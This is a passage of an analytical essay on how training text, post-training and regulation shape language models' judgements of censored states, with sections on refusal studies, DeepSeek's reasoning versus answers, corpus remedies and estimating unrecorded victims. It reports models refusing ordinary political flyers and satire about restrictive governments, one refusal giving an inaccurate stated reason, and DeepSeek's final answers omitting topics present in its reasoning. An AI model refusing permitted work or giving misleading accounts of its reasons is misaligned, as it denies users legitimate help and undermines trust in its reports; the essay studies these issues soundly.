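Training text and post-training could both contribute to the pattern, so these results do not contradict the experiment in which extra pretraining on Chinese state media made Llama 2's answers more favourable to China's government. Bladon and Bent held the pretraining text fixed and compared models before and after post-training. Waight and colleagues varied the text and then gave every copy the same standard post-training in English. That post-training cannot explain why the copies differed, and it did not erase the effect of the added text.

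Bladon and Bent say they cannot rule out that a base model also holds preferences that a forced choice does not reveal. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer. Suppose half of those writers would favour China at odds of 18 to 1, and the other half would favour the other country at the same odds. The model's average answer would be neutral. If post-training then taught it to write like the first group, its score would rise to about +2.9 without its having learned anything new about China. The training text would have supplied the preference, and the developer would have selected it, perhaps unintentionally.

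The base models' answers in Chinese are some evidence that training text has an effect. All seven models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If the direction were random, all seven would shift the same way only about one time in 64. The average shift was about 0.3, far smaller than the effect of post-training on Qwen. But Bladon and Bent had another language model, Claude, translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, so the base models may simply have continued in that style.

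Developers' choices also don't explain well why, across 37 countries, models answering in the national language described governments more favourably where the press was less free. An American company has no obvious reason to make its model's answers about Turkmenistan's government more favourable in Turkmen. The pattern also doesn't seem to come from developers making English answers unusually critical, because Waight and colleagues still found it when they used Spanish or Chinese for comparison instead. Post-training could still contribute if developers do less of it in smaller languages, because answers in those languages would then keep more of the tone of the training text.

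### Refusing to criticise a government

Refusals are probably the clearest case of a slant that comes mainly from post-training. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, tested ten commercial models in March 2026. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It asked the models in English for protest flyers and satirical limericks about these places' leaders and institutions.

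Behind the overall refusal rates of 34% for restrictive places and 14% for open ones are large differences between models. The Board's report gives separate rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refusals, open places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
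| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The two Gemini models come from the same company, which probably pretrained them on similar text. If so, the difference in their refusal rates arose after pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles every time, but never against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Its refusal to write one against Turkey's president included the claim that its rule applied to any political figure "regardless of country". The Board points out that the reasons given in a refusal don't reliably explain why the model refused.

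These refusals do not show that the models favoured restrictive governments. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi, but when asked whether to support the Chinese Communist Party, it answered no and cited human rights. Overall, the models refused to give opinions on the governments of open and restrictive places at the same rate, 41%. When they did answer, they recommended supporting the governments of open places more often.

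The models were also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. But 57% of the responses advising against these protests mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of those advising against protests in open places. This looks more like concern for the protester's safety than approval of the government. Whatever the reason, a user who asks for a flyer still gets less criticism of the censored state.

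Training text may have contributed in a way the argument does not cover. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise Thailand's king, it mentioned the country's law against insulting the monarchy, which it must have learned about somewhere. Documents about censorship might therefore make a model more cautious about criticising a government, rather than more suspicious of that government's clean record.

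The Board says it cannot determine the causes. It suggests that training text may explain some of the weaker differences, while post-training more probably explains the consistent ones. The sample of ten places is also small, and Taiwan does not fit the pattern. It protects speech strongly but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, perhaps because models treat anything about Taiwan as sensitive.

Newer models may behave differently. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how 19 models handled requests based on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the claim that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Ten models treated these claims much like other political topics. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the requests, compared with 70% of those based on harmless claims. The Board used different requests, so comparing the two studies cannot show that Anthropic fixed the problem.

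### DeepSeek's reasoning and its final answers

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can check whether the answer leaves out anything in the reasoning. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material that Chinese censors have removed. In February and March 2025, they asked the model in Chinese to comment on each topic.

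DeepSeek blocked or returned nothing for 12 topics. For another 72, about 11% of the total, its reasoning contained at least one keyword from the topic but its final answer contained none. The model did not do this on any of 20 comparison topics from outside China, including the killing of George Floyd and the riot at the US Capitol. A Chinese user could therefore get normal answers about well-known American failures but evasive ones about some Chinese failures.

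The audit is good evidence that DeepSeek avoided the subject of the censored events, but it does not show how much the model had learned about each one. The keywords came from the question, so the reasoning could have included them just by repeating it. A person would have to check whether the reasoning also contained facts that were not in the question.

Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have produced. R1's actual answers used words such as "government", "law" and "oversight" less often than V3's. Some of that difference may come from the two models' writing styles, since V3 has its own post-training and is not a neutral standard. The audit also cannot separate the effects of training text, post-training and the company's filters around the model.

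Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, offer one way to tell filters from post-training. They assume that error messages and identical preset replies come from filters, and that refusals the model composes itself come from post-training. They asked 14 models in six languages about political figures and found that the models mostly refused or omitted information in ways that suited their developer's home audience.

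Noels and colleagues' measure of omissions would miss most effects of documentation asymmetry, though, because they count something as omitted only if enough of the other models mention it. If censors had kept an abuse out of every model's training text, no model would mention it, so it would not be counted as omitted.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models refused requests about China more often than identical requests about a foreign or fictional country. This was also true of models that anyone can download and run without the company's service, so filters are not the whole explanation. The models were also more likely to refuse requests that could help people organise, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Chinese social media censors had the same priority in 2011. Developers may have trained their models to follow similar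 rules, though the study cannot rule out that the models learned them from censored text.

### Home-country favour

A simple version of the rival explanation predicts that each model will favour its developer's country. Most models did so in the press freedom ratings, but Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) found a less consistent pattern in ratings of leaders. For *Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, they had four models rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

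DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the three Western models did. But it consistently rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and it rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. In a separate question about countries and territories, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok was highly favourable to Volodymyr Zelenskyy while Elon Musk, who owns its developer, was publicly criticising him.

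DeepSeek put Taiwan first, which would be unlikely if developers' loyalties determined the ratings. Its mixed results make more sense if English-language text led it to rate Western countries and their allies generally favourably, and post-training then raised its rating of Xi. For an earlier DeepSeek model, 46% of the training documents were in English. DeepSeek also rated China and Xi higher when questioned in Chinese than in English.

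DeepSeek's reasoning gives more direct evidence of rules about Xi. When the model was asked to rate him, its reasoning included a note to avoid "commentary on domestic policies", and it then answered that "we resolutely support" his leadership. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign of an explicit rule. It probably is, although a model could also learn to write such notes from examples of cautious answers, without being given an explicit rule.

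### An experiment with invented countries

None of these studies measures whether a model allows for unequal reporting, because nobody knows the true amount of wrongdoing in real countries. Researchers could get around this by inventing the countries. They would decide how many people each country's police torture, choose what share of the cases reaches the press, and train models on the resulting news. Four types of country would be enough:

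| Type | Actual cases | Reporting rate | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| B | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| C | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| D | 600 | 60% | 360 |

Type C has six times as much torture as type A but the same number of recorded cases, so a model that follows the records will treat the two alike. Type B has as much torture as A but far fewer recorded cases, so the model will rate B better than A.

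One country of each type would not be enough, because models react to the sound of a name. In Bladon and Bent's tests, Qwen favoured an invented country called Zhaodong and disfavoured one called Bretherland. Researchers could use 12 countries of each type, assign the names at random, and repeat the training with the names reassigned. Every country would also need the same total amount of text, with ordinary news about weather, sport and trade making up the difference. In a second version, the amount of ordinary news would rise in proportion to the number of recorded cases. That would show whether models respond to the number of accusations or to their share of the text.

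The researchers would then train two copies of a base model on this news. One copy would also get documents that disclose the censorship, such as accounts of journalists' trials and a study estimating that only one case in ten reaches print. Similar studies would put the rate in the freer countries at six in ten. The other copy would instead get an equal number of documents about something irrelevant, such as railways. The researchers would mix the invented text with ordinary web pages throughout the extra training, so that it would not simply be the last thing the copies learned.

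Each copy would then estimate how many people the police torture in each country. The researchers would fit its estimates to this equation:

ln(estimate) = a + b ln(actual cases) + c ln(reporting rate)

A model that repeats the number of recorded cases has b = 1 and c = 1, while one that corrects fully for the reporting rate has b = 1 and c = 0. For a country of type B, the first model would estimate 10, the second 100, and a model with c = 0.5 about 32. A negative c would mean the model had overcorrected and was too harsh on poorly documented countries.

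Without the disclosing documents, a c of 1 would not be a mistake, because nothing in the training text would show that the reporting rates differ. Researchers can test the third premise by measuring how far c falls when those documents are included. If c stayed near 1, they would need to ask the model how much of each country's torture reaches the press, to check that it had learned from the documents. A model that answered correctly but still repeated the recorded count would be behaving as the premise describes.

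To compare training text with developers' choices, the researchers would test each copy before post-training and after each of two alternative versions of post-training. One version would reward accurate and helpful answers, and the other would add a rule to be careful when criticising governments. Neither would mention the invented countries, so any change in how the model treated them would have to come from a general habit. If c was high in the base model and stayed high, the main cause would be the text and the way the model learned from it. If c was low in the base model and rose after post-training, the developer would have made the model stop using something it had learned.

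Base models continue text instead of answering questions, so researchers could give them the start of an encyclopedia entry and let them fill in the number. They would need many different openings, since a base model might continue one in the voice of a government spokesman and another in the voice of a human rights group. Open-ended questions about each government would also be useful, because a model might estimate the number correctly and still describe the censored state more favourably.

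Models will also bring associations from the real world. A model might raise its estimate for a censored country without using the reporting rate, because its training text says that real governments that censor often torture people. To check for this, the researchers could add countries where only 10% of cases are reported because the telephone network is poor. A somewhat higher estimate for the censored countries could be reasonable, but a model that corrected only for censorship would be responding to the government's reputation rather than to the missing reports.

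The task would probably be easier in the experiment than in reality. The invented documents would state the reporting rates clearly and agree with one another, whereas real evidence about censorship is scattered and disputed, and seldom gives a figure. Models that failed to allow for reporting rates in the experiment would be unlikely to do so for real countries, and models that succeeded might still fail when nobody had written the rates down.

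## Changing the training text or the question

If a model's judgements reflect the unequal records it was trained on, its developer can change the training text by adding missing documents, giving some documents less weight or labelling each one with its source. These changes require retraining the model, and they may not help much if the slant enters in post-training, as Bladon and Bent argue. It is cheaper to leave the model alone and change the text it is given along with the user's question.

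### Adding what a censor kept out

Exile newspapers, leaked files and databases of survivors' testimony can supply facts that a censored state's press never printed. The Llama 2 experiment suggests that a few thousand documents can affect a model, although the same number of exile documents scattered through an ordinary training corpus would probably have a much smaller effect.

North Korea shows why testimony is worth adding to the training text. The government denies that it runs political prison camps and refused to admit a United Nations commission of inquiry in 2013. The commission heard more than 80 witnesses in public and interviewed over 240 others in confidence, and its 2014 report described the camps in detail. Without testimony from people who had escaped, a model would have little to learn from except satellite pictures and official denials.

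These witnesses are not a random sample of North Koreans, however. Of the roughly 34,000 who have reached South Korea, about three-quarters came from two provinces on the Chinese border, where only about an eighth of the population lives. Suppose the police have detained 40% of people in those provinces and 10% of people elsewhere. The two shares would then be:

among witnesses: 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5%

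in the whole country: 0.125 × 40% + 0.875 × 10% ≈ 14%

A model that treated the testimony as typical would estimate more than double the true figure. The developer could give witnesses from the border less weight, but this works only if those who fled resemble the neighbours who stayed. People the police have detained have more reason to flee, so the corrected figure could still be too high. For the worst abuses, the estimate may instead be too low, because nobody who died in a camp can testify.

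Repetition in the training text can also make one witness's account look like the accounts of many. Shin Dong-hyuk, the best-known camp survivor, was the subject of a bestselling book and testified to the UN commission. In January 2015 he admitted that parts of his story were wrong, including the locations of some events. By then interviews, reviews and translations had spread the first version widely. The commission's main findings did not depend on him because it had many other witnesses. But a model trained on all the retellings could treat his account as agreement among many people. A developer who adds testimony should therefore keep track of which documents repeat the same person's account, and include the corrections too.

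### Giving state media less weight

To reduce the influence of state-coordinated media, a developer can multiply each document's contribution to the training sum by a weight:

L = −Σ w(d) log p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability the model gives to document d, and w(d) is the document's weight, which is 1 for ordinary text and less than 1 for state text. A weight of zero has the same effect as removing the document from the training text.

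Some developers already filter training text to account for censorship. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose builders removed Russian state propaganda in two ways. They blocked known propaganda domains in every language, using sources such as a list from Latvia's media regulator. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state on those topics, so the surviving pages are mostly one-sided. This second step applies the argument from documentation asymmetry, but it can also discard the work of exiled journalists who write in Russian about the war in Ukraine.

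In *SWARM* (2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A domain blocklist missed most of the marked results because such material also appears on mainstream sites.

Judging each document by its content worked better, but not well enough to be safe. The best language model reached an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of propaganda that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If both shares are 73% and 100 in every 1,000 documents support propaganda, the filter catches 73 of them and wrongly flags 27 of the other 900. If only 10 in 1,000 do, the same filter catches about 7 and wrongly flags about 30. The smaller language models in the study also tended to mistake documents about a narrative for documents that endorsed it, so a developer who filtered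 with one of them could delete articles that rebut the propaganda.

Filtering out "state media" could also remove useful text. In the database that Li and colleagues used, Radio Free Asia has the same "state controlled" rating as Xinhua, so a filter based on that rating would remove one of the main outside sources on Xinjiang. It would also remove scarce text in small languages. Outlets with such ratings supply 58.5% of the state media pages in Uyghur, so deleting them would remove about a tenth of all Uyghur text.

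Giving state articles more or less weight in training cannot restore criticism that censors deleted. In the earlier example, where censors deleted 125 of 300 critical pages, counting each of the 175 remaining critical pages about 1.7 times would bring the critical share back to 30%. But the model would learn nothing about the events described on the missing pages, and it would train more heavily on the criticism that censors had allowed, such as complaints about corrupt local officials.

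### Labelling documents with their source

A historian reads a palace newspaper differently because its title is printed at the top, but models are often trained on only the text of a page. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tests putting each document's web address in front of it during pretraining. In a final phase, the model trains on documents without addresses so that it can also answer questions that don't include one. After training, adding a suitable address to a prompt can steer the model's answer. The benefit to pretraining remained when the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, so the labels seem to work mainly by grouping documents that share a source.

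Labelling training text with web addresses can speed up learning. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score that an ordinary model reached with 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic did not noticeably change the speed of training.

These tests measured general performance, not whether a model gives less weight to a censored newspaper. To encourage that, a label might also need to describe press conditions, for example by giving the country's World Press Freedom Index score for the year of publication. The failure of the quality labels weakly suggests that such a score might add little to the address. The score might still help if the corpus contained plenty of text explaining what censorship does to newspapers, because the model could then connect the score with those effects.

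Labelling can also make models worse at some tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages with known rules. When prompts were short, models trained on labelled text were worse at inferring a document's hidden features than models trained without labels. When prompts were longer, they did equally well. If the same holds for real text, labels could make a model's answers worse on brief questions, such as whether a named country is a democracy, because these provide little context.

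A country's score can also mislead the model about a particular publication. A small newspaper that defies a censor would have the same poor score as the government's own paper, and the model might learn to discount the reporters who took the greatest risks. To avoid this, the label would have to describe the outlet as well as the country. Labels also attach only to documents that exist, so the model cannot learn from them which stories a newspaper was forced to drop.

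### Retrieving sources in several languages

A chatbot that searches the web can use sources in languages other than that of the question. This is a more thorough remedy than asking in English, which did not reliably remove the slant in the tests with two Chinese scripts. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gave models Wikipedia articles in various languages before asking who owned a disputed territory. The answers were more consistent and depended less on the language of the question when models received articles in several languages than when they received articles only in the question's language.

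Unlike governments, however, Wikipedia's editors work under a common policy of neutrality. Li and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with state media, using 720 questions about 251 territories and the same four models. The models read either outlets from only the country whose language the question was in, or outlets from all the countries that claimed the territory. Every model answered more consistently across languages and showed less geopolitical bias when it read outlets from all the claimants.

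The pooled sources also gave the lowest agreement with the answer key. Across all conditions, state media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in 6 and raised it in 2. Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8, but they had an advantage because the answer key also came from Wikipedia. Territorial claims are also a special case, because "correct" partly means "as most of the world recognises".

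The experiment still shows a danger, which is that a model can become consistent by giving the same wrong answer in every language. If it is given one careful investigation of a massacre and three official denials, it may call the event "disputed" in every language. Adding languages helps most when it adds independent accounts, and much less when it adds another government's official statements. A search cannot find a record of the massacre if no outlet in any language reported it.

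### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. Salnikov and colleagues tried this in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, using 109 historical events that involved two of Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States. The researchers gave each model a neutral description of an event and two national accounts of it. The model could choose either account, call both wrong or call both equally correct. In a second round, the researchers added a request to make sure the answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes.

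The table shows how often the models chose the American account of an event that involved the United States and China.

| Model | Plain question | Asked to be unbiased | Countries named | Told to answer as a Chinese patriot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 4.8% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71.4% | 66.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.0% | 35.7% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 23.8% | 38.1% | 0% |

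Each model gave 42 answers, three for each of 14 such events. GPT-4o-mini's change after the request to be unbiased therefore amounts to one answer, and each of the other changes to two. Stating which country held which view had a much larger effect on GigaChat, a Russian model, which then called both accounts equally correct 62% of the time.

The patriot instruction shows that a prompt can change these models' answers substantially if it specifies a direction. "Be unbiased" specifies none, and it gives no grounds for changing an answer that the model already rates as fair. The test also has no standard for judging which account is true. Choosing the American account of an event is a mistake only if the Chinese account is at least as good, and calling both equally correct can be an evasion.

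Later work suggests that a small change in a request can matter more. In the 2026 study of policies with different supporters, asking DeepSeek to explain its rating had a large effect, but it widened the gap between China and the United States. Of the 2026 results, the retrieval experiment is the better evidence that changing a model's input can reduce a slant, although it improved consistency and reduced accuracy.

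An instruction about censorship would have to be more specific than a request to be fair. It could require the model, before comparing two countries, to describe how freely people in each can report the abuse in question and which outsiders have investigated it. The model would then have to use its information about the sources, and a user could check that reasoning.

Such an instruction could also make a model's judgements of censored states too harsh. A model told to distrust the Soviet government's account of Novocherkassk might repeat the rumours of hundreds of dead instead of the 24 that investigators later counted. To test this, researchers could give a model short files on invented countries, including a censored state where foreign inspectors had full access to the prisons and found little abuse. If the instruction made the model judge that state more harshly, the model would be treating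 censorship as a sign of guilt and ignoring the inspectors' findings.

### Why deleting self-criticism is the wrong repair

Trimming the larger record would either leave the comparison wrong or remove most of the evidence. Take the two invented countries from earlier, with 60 reports from country A's 100 cases of torture and 30 from country B's 1,000. Deleting half of A's reports would make the counts equal, although B's police torture ten times as many people. To get the ratio right, the developer would have to delete 57 of A's 60 reports, in effect censoring A's record as B's censor did B's. The training text would then cover only 3% of the torture cases in each country.

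Those 57 reports are true, and people need them for more than comparing countries. A victim's lawyer may ask how a police department handled earlier complaints, and a student may ask what happened at Kent State. A model without the documents could not answer these questions and would be more likely to accept a false denial. The reports may also help it judge B, since court records from open societies explain in detail how officers hide a beating.

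Choi and colleagues give a more general reason to reject this kind of balance. They say bias can mean either a departure from the ideal of treating every group equally or a departure from reality. Research on race and gender mostly uses the first meaning. For countries they prefer the second, because governments behave differently and each has its own correct description. They use votes at the United Nations to represent reality, which is a poor measure for human rights, but their distinction is still valid. The aim is to describe each country accurately, and two equally long lists of crimes would seldom do that.

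If 500 websites carry the same agency report of one shooting, a developer can delete most of the copies from the training text and lose little information. But separate accounts by witnesses, reporters and courts should stay, because they confirm or correct one another.

### Who decides

Every correction described here gives someone the power to decide which sources are propaganda or which accusations are reliable, and governments have begun to claim some of that power.

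China's rules are more direct. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the mainland public to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, sets tests for applying such principles. Before collecting from a source, a developer must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use any of the source. Such content includes incitement to subvert the state and "harming the national image", the latter with no exception for true statements.

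The threshold is stricter than it looks because it applies to whole sources. Suppose a foreign newspaper's site has 10,000 articles and a sample suggests that 600 of them harm China's image. That share, 6%, is over the threshold, so the developer can't use the other 9,400 articles either. An archive of exile testimony would almost certainly fail.

Developers can't comply by making a model refuse to talk about politics, because the standard calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". At least 90% of a model's sampled output must also be free of the listed risks. Developers therefore need models that give acceptable answers, and outsiders will find this harder to notice than a refusal.

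It is unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. It is formally only recommended, though it supports the registration of AI services. An introduction to the English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text expresses doubt that its stricter measures are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies compete. In September 2026, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported the internet regulator's statement that chatbots including Doubao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training and output content. The campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, so the statement is weak evidence about political text.

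According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, a companion standard requires developers to attach source information to every training sample. Similar labels could help a model discount state media. But the source information would work equally well for finding and deleting text by the state's critics. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes in *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of the 2024 draft, that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

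The American rules cover what the federal government buys. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires purchased language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In the White House budget office's memo of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to write both principles into new contracts. The memo also lets agencies ask whether a developer has modified a model to comply with another government's regulations, which could reveal the effects of China's rules. The memo lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

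The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, has since softened the wording in its own contract clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Formal rulemaking is still to follow, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon has hardened its wording. Its memo of 20 October called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied template contract language, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

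The American policy requires models to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This would support a correction for censorship, because a censored state's record is plainly incomplete. The risk is that the administration would judge whether models are neutral, and it has cut its own human rights reports and been accused of slanting them. The order has no list of forbidden facts like China's, and a company can decline to sell to the government. But a developer that wants the contracts may decide that a frank account of American police violence is not worth an argument with an official, and may then sell the same cautious model to everyone else.

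Developers who choose which sources to remove from the training text or give less weight are not automatically more neutral than a regulator, and they usually publish less about their choices. They could list the affected sources, with the reason for each, and let outside researchers compare the model's answers with and without the change. A newspaper wrongly classed as propaganda could then at least find out and object.

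## Estimating what was never recorded

Changing a training corpus cannot recover records that were never made. Statisticians who study wars and repression face the same problem, and they estimate how much is missing from the record. When a user asks a language model to compare two countries, it could use their published estimates or reason in a similar way.

### Two lists of victims

Capture-recapture, a method best known from wildlife biology, estimates the size of a population from the overlap between incomplete lists. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, lets them go and later makes a second catch. If few fish in the second catch carry marks, the lake must hold many more fish than the biologist marked. When researchers count the dead, they treat a name on one list as the mark and check whether it appears on another.

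Suppose a church group has the names of 200 people whom a regime killed, a lawyers' association has 150, and 30 names appear on both lists. The lawyers found 30 of the church's 200 victims, or 15%. If they also found 15% of all victims, their 150 names imply this total:

total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 320 different people, so 680 victims are on neither.

The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap, so careful matching of names matters a great deal. If the lists shared 60 names instead of 30, the total would halve to 500, and the number of victims on neither list would fall from 680 to 210. If clerks missed five of the 30 matches because of different spellings, the estimate would rise to 1,200.

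The formula also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a victim on one list is no more or less likely than others to be on the other. If the church sends victims' families to the lawyers, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Rendon (2012), in *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts' Casualties*, describes the opposite case, in which a family that has reported a death to two organisations without getting justice may not bother to tell a third. The overlap is then too small and the estimate too high.

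Victims also differ in how easy they are to find. A trade union leader from the capital may be on every list and a farmer on none, which makes the estimate too low. If another 500 people had died in a secret prison that no news ever left, the two lists would be the same, and the formula would still give 1,000 instead of 1,500. Capture-recapture works best for victims whom the list-makers could have found but happened to miss, rather than those whom a censor has successfully hidden.

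With more lists, researchers can check some of these assumptions. Three lists give seven possible patterns of presence and absence for a recorded victim, and six lists give 63, so researchers can see which lists share more names than chance would produce. But nobody can observe the victims who are on no list. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) explains that the result depends on how well a model fitted to the recorded victims also describes the unrecorded ones.

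A training corpus would be a poor source of lists, because websites that name a victim often copy the name from one another. If a language model treated the copies as independent lists, they would overlap almost completely, and its estimate of the number of unrecorded victims would be close to zero.

### The dispute over Peru's dead

The best-known argument about this method concerns the 1980–2000 war between the Peruvian state and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. Before a truth commission began work in 2001, human rights groups and the state ombudsman had documented about 9,000 deaths and, according to Rendon, attributed more than 90% of them to the state. The commission's interviewers added about 15,000 deaths, most of them killings by the Shining Path.

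In 2003 analysts for Peru's truth commission used capture-recapture to estimate 69,280 deaths, 46% of them caused by the Shining Path and 30% by the state. The lists of victims they worked from had recorded the two sides' killings very unevenly. One human rights group's list had 2,933 victims of the state and only 78 of the Shining Path, so a reader who relied on it would have blamed the state for nearly all the killings.

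This unevenness made the Shining Path's victims hard to estimate. Nearly all their names came from the commission's own interviews, so most of the 59 regions had little overlap to measure. The analysts instead estimated the total number of victims of both sides and subtracted their estimate of the state's victims.

Rendon objected that this inflates the result. He compared it to catching raccoons repeatedly and possums only once each, then estimating the number of possums by subtracting the raccoons from a combined total for both animals.

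| Killed by | True number | List 1 | List 2 | Both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 200 | 60 | 100 | 30 | 200 |
| Guerrillas | 400 | 200 | 20 | 10 | 400 |
| Either | 600 | 260 | 120 | 40 | 780 |

Each separate estimate is correct, but the combined one is too high because each list over-represents the victims of a different side. Subtracting the state's 200 victims from the combined estimate of 780 leaves 580 victims of the guerrillas, when the true number is 400.

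Rendon's own estimate in 2012 was about 28,000 deaths, 60% of them caused by the state. In 2019, Rendon published an estimate of about 48,000, again attributing more deaths to the state than to the Shining Path. HRDAG's *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* explains that Rendon had estimated deaths in the nine regions with enough data and extrapolated to the other 50. HRDAG, whose researchers had worked on the commission's figures, replied that those nine regions were unrepresentative.

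A new list strengthened the reply. Between 2003 and 2006 a Peruvian ministry collected 20,468 records of its own, many of them about the Shining Path. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019) combines these with the earlier records and counts 19,636 documented killings by the guerrillas, after using statistics to infer the perpetrator where the records didn't identify one. Rendon's estimate of all such killings, recorded or not, was 18,341, but the total cannot be smaller than the documented count.

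HRDAG also showed what the simple two-list formula would give. Of the 19,636 victims, 4,340 were in both sets of records, 6,294 only in the older set and 9,002 only in the ministry's:

missing from both = 6,294 × 9,002 / 4,340 ≈ 13,055

That makes about 32,700 killings by the Shining Path. HRDAG warns against relying on this figure because the two sets of records were not independent.

Rendon answered that the documented count was much closer to 18,341 than to the commission's 31,331. This is a weak defence, because a documented count is only a minimum. Rendon also fairly criticises the commission's subtraction method for sometimes producing negative numbers of killings, and HRDAG accepts that the 2003 estimates could be improved. HRDAG's reply depends on good matching, since undetected duplicates would make the documented count too high. By HRDAG's calculation, Rendon's figure could be right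 only if the clerks had missed a great many duplicates.

With the ministry's list, Manrique-Vallier and colleagues could estimate the Shining Path's victims directly. Their preferred estimate was 58,234 deaths in total, 33,736 of them caused by the Shining Path and 22,331 by the state. A second estimate put the total at 65,958. In both, the Shining Path killed more people than the 31,331 that the commission had calculated by subtraction, so the inflation that Rendon warned about does not seem to have made the commission's figure too high. However, all three researchers had worked on the original study, and an independent team would have more reason to look for its mistakes.

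The two new totals come from the same data and nearly the same model, but differ in a mild starting assumption about how likely a victim was to be on a list. Their 95% intervals, 56,741 to 61,289 and 61,462 to 75,387, do not overlap. Each interval describes the uncertainty that remains if the assumptions are right. In a few regions where the lists had hardly any names in common, the estimate grew without limit until the researchers assumed that victims were easier to record. Lists from a censored state would often have this problem.

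Rendon also worried that a truth commission's authority turns an uncertain estimate into an official fact. Language models could make this worse, because the figure "69,280" appears online far more often than explanations of how it was estimated. A model would serve readers better by giving the range of estimates and mentioning the dispute than by giving the exact figure alone.

### When the reports become stricter

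Capture-recapture needs lists of names, but for most countries researchers have only yearly reports and the scores that coders derive from them. Those scores barely changed, on average, over 35 years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that governments' conduct had improved, but that the scores didn't show it because monitors were looking harder for abuse, looking in more places and counting more acts as abuse.

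The State Department's report on Guatemala grew from 3,930 words for 1981 to 32,064 for 2001, and its section on torture grew from 329 words to 3,669. Guatemala got the worst score for torture in both years, though 1981 fell within the army's campaign of mass killing. Courts became stricter too. In a 1999 case against France, the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classed as inhuman treatment might count as torture in future.

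Fariss treats a government's true respect for human rights as a hidden quantity, θ, which each score reflects imperfectly. The probability that a country gets the worst score in a given year is:

P(worst score) = F(α − βθ)

Here β measures how closely the score follows real conduct, α measures how strict the standard is, and F is a function that turns any number into a probability. When β is 1 and α and θ are both 0, the probability is 50%. If the government then improves and θ rises to 1, the probability falls to 27%. If the standard also tightens and α rises to 1, the probability returns to 50%, and the scores no longer reflect the improvement.

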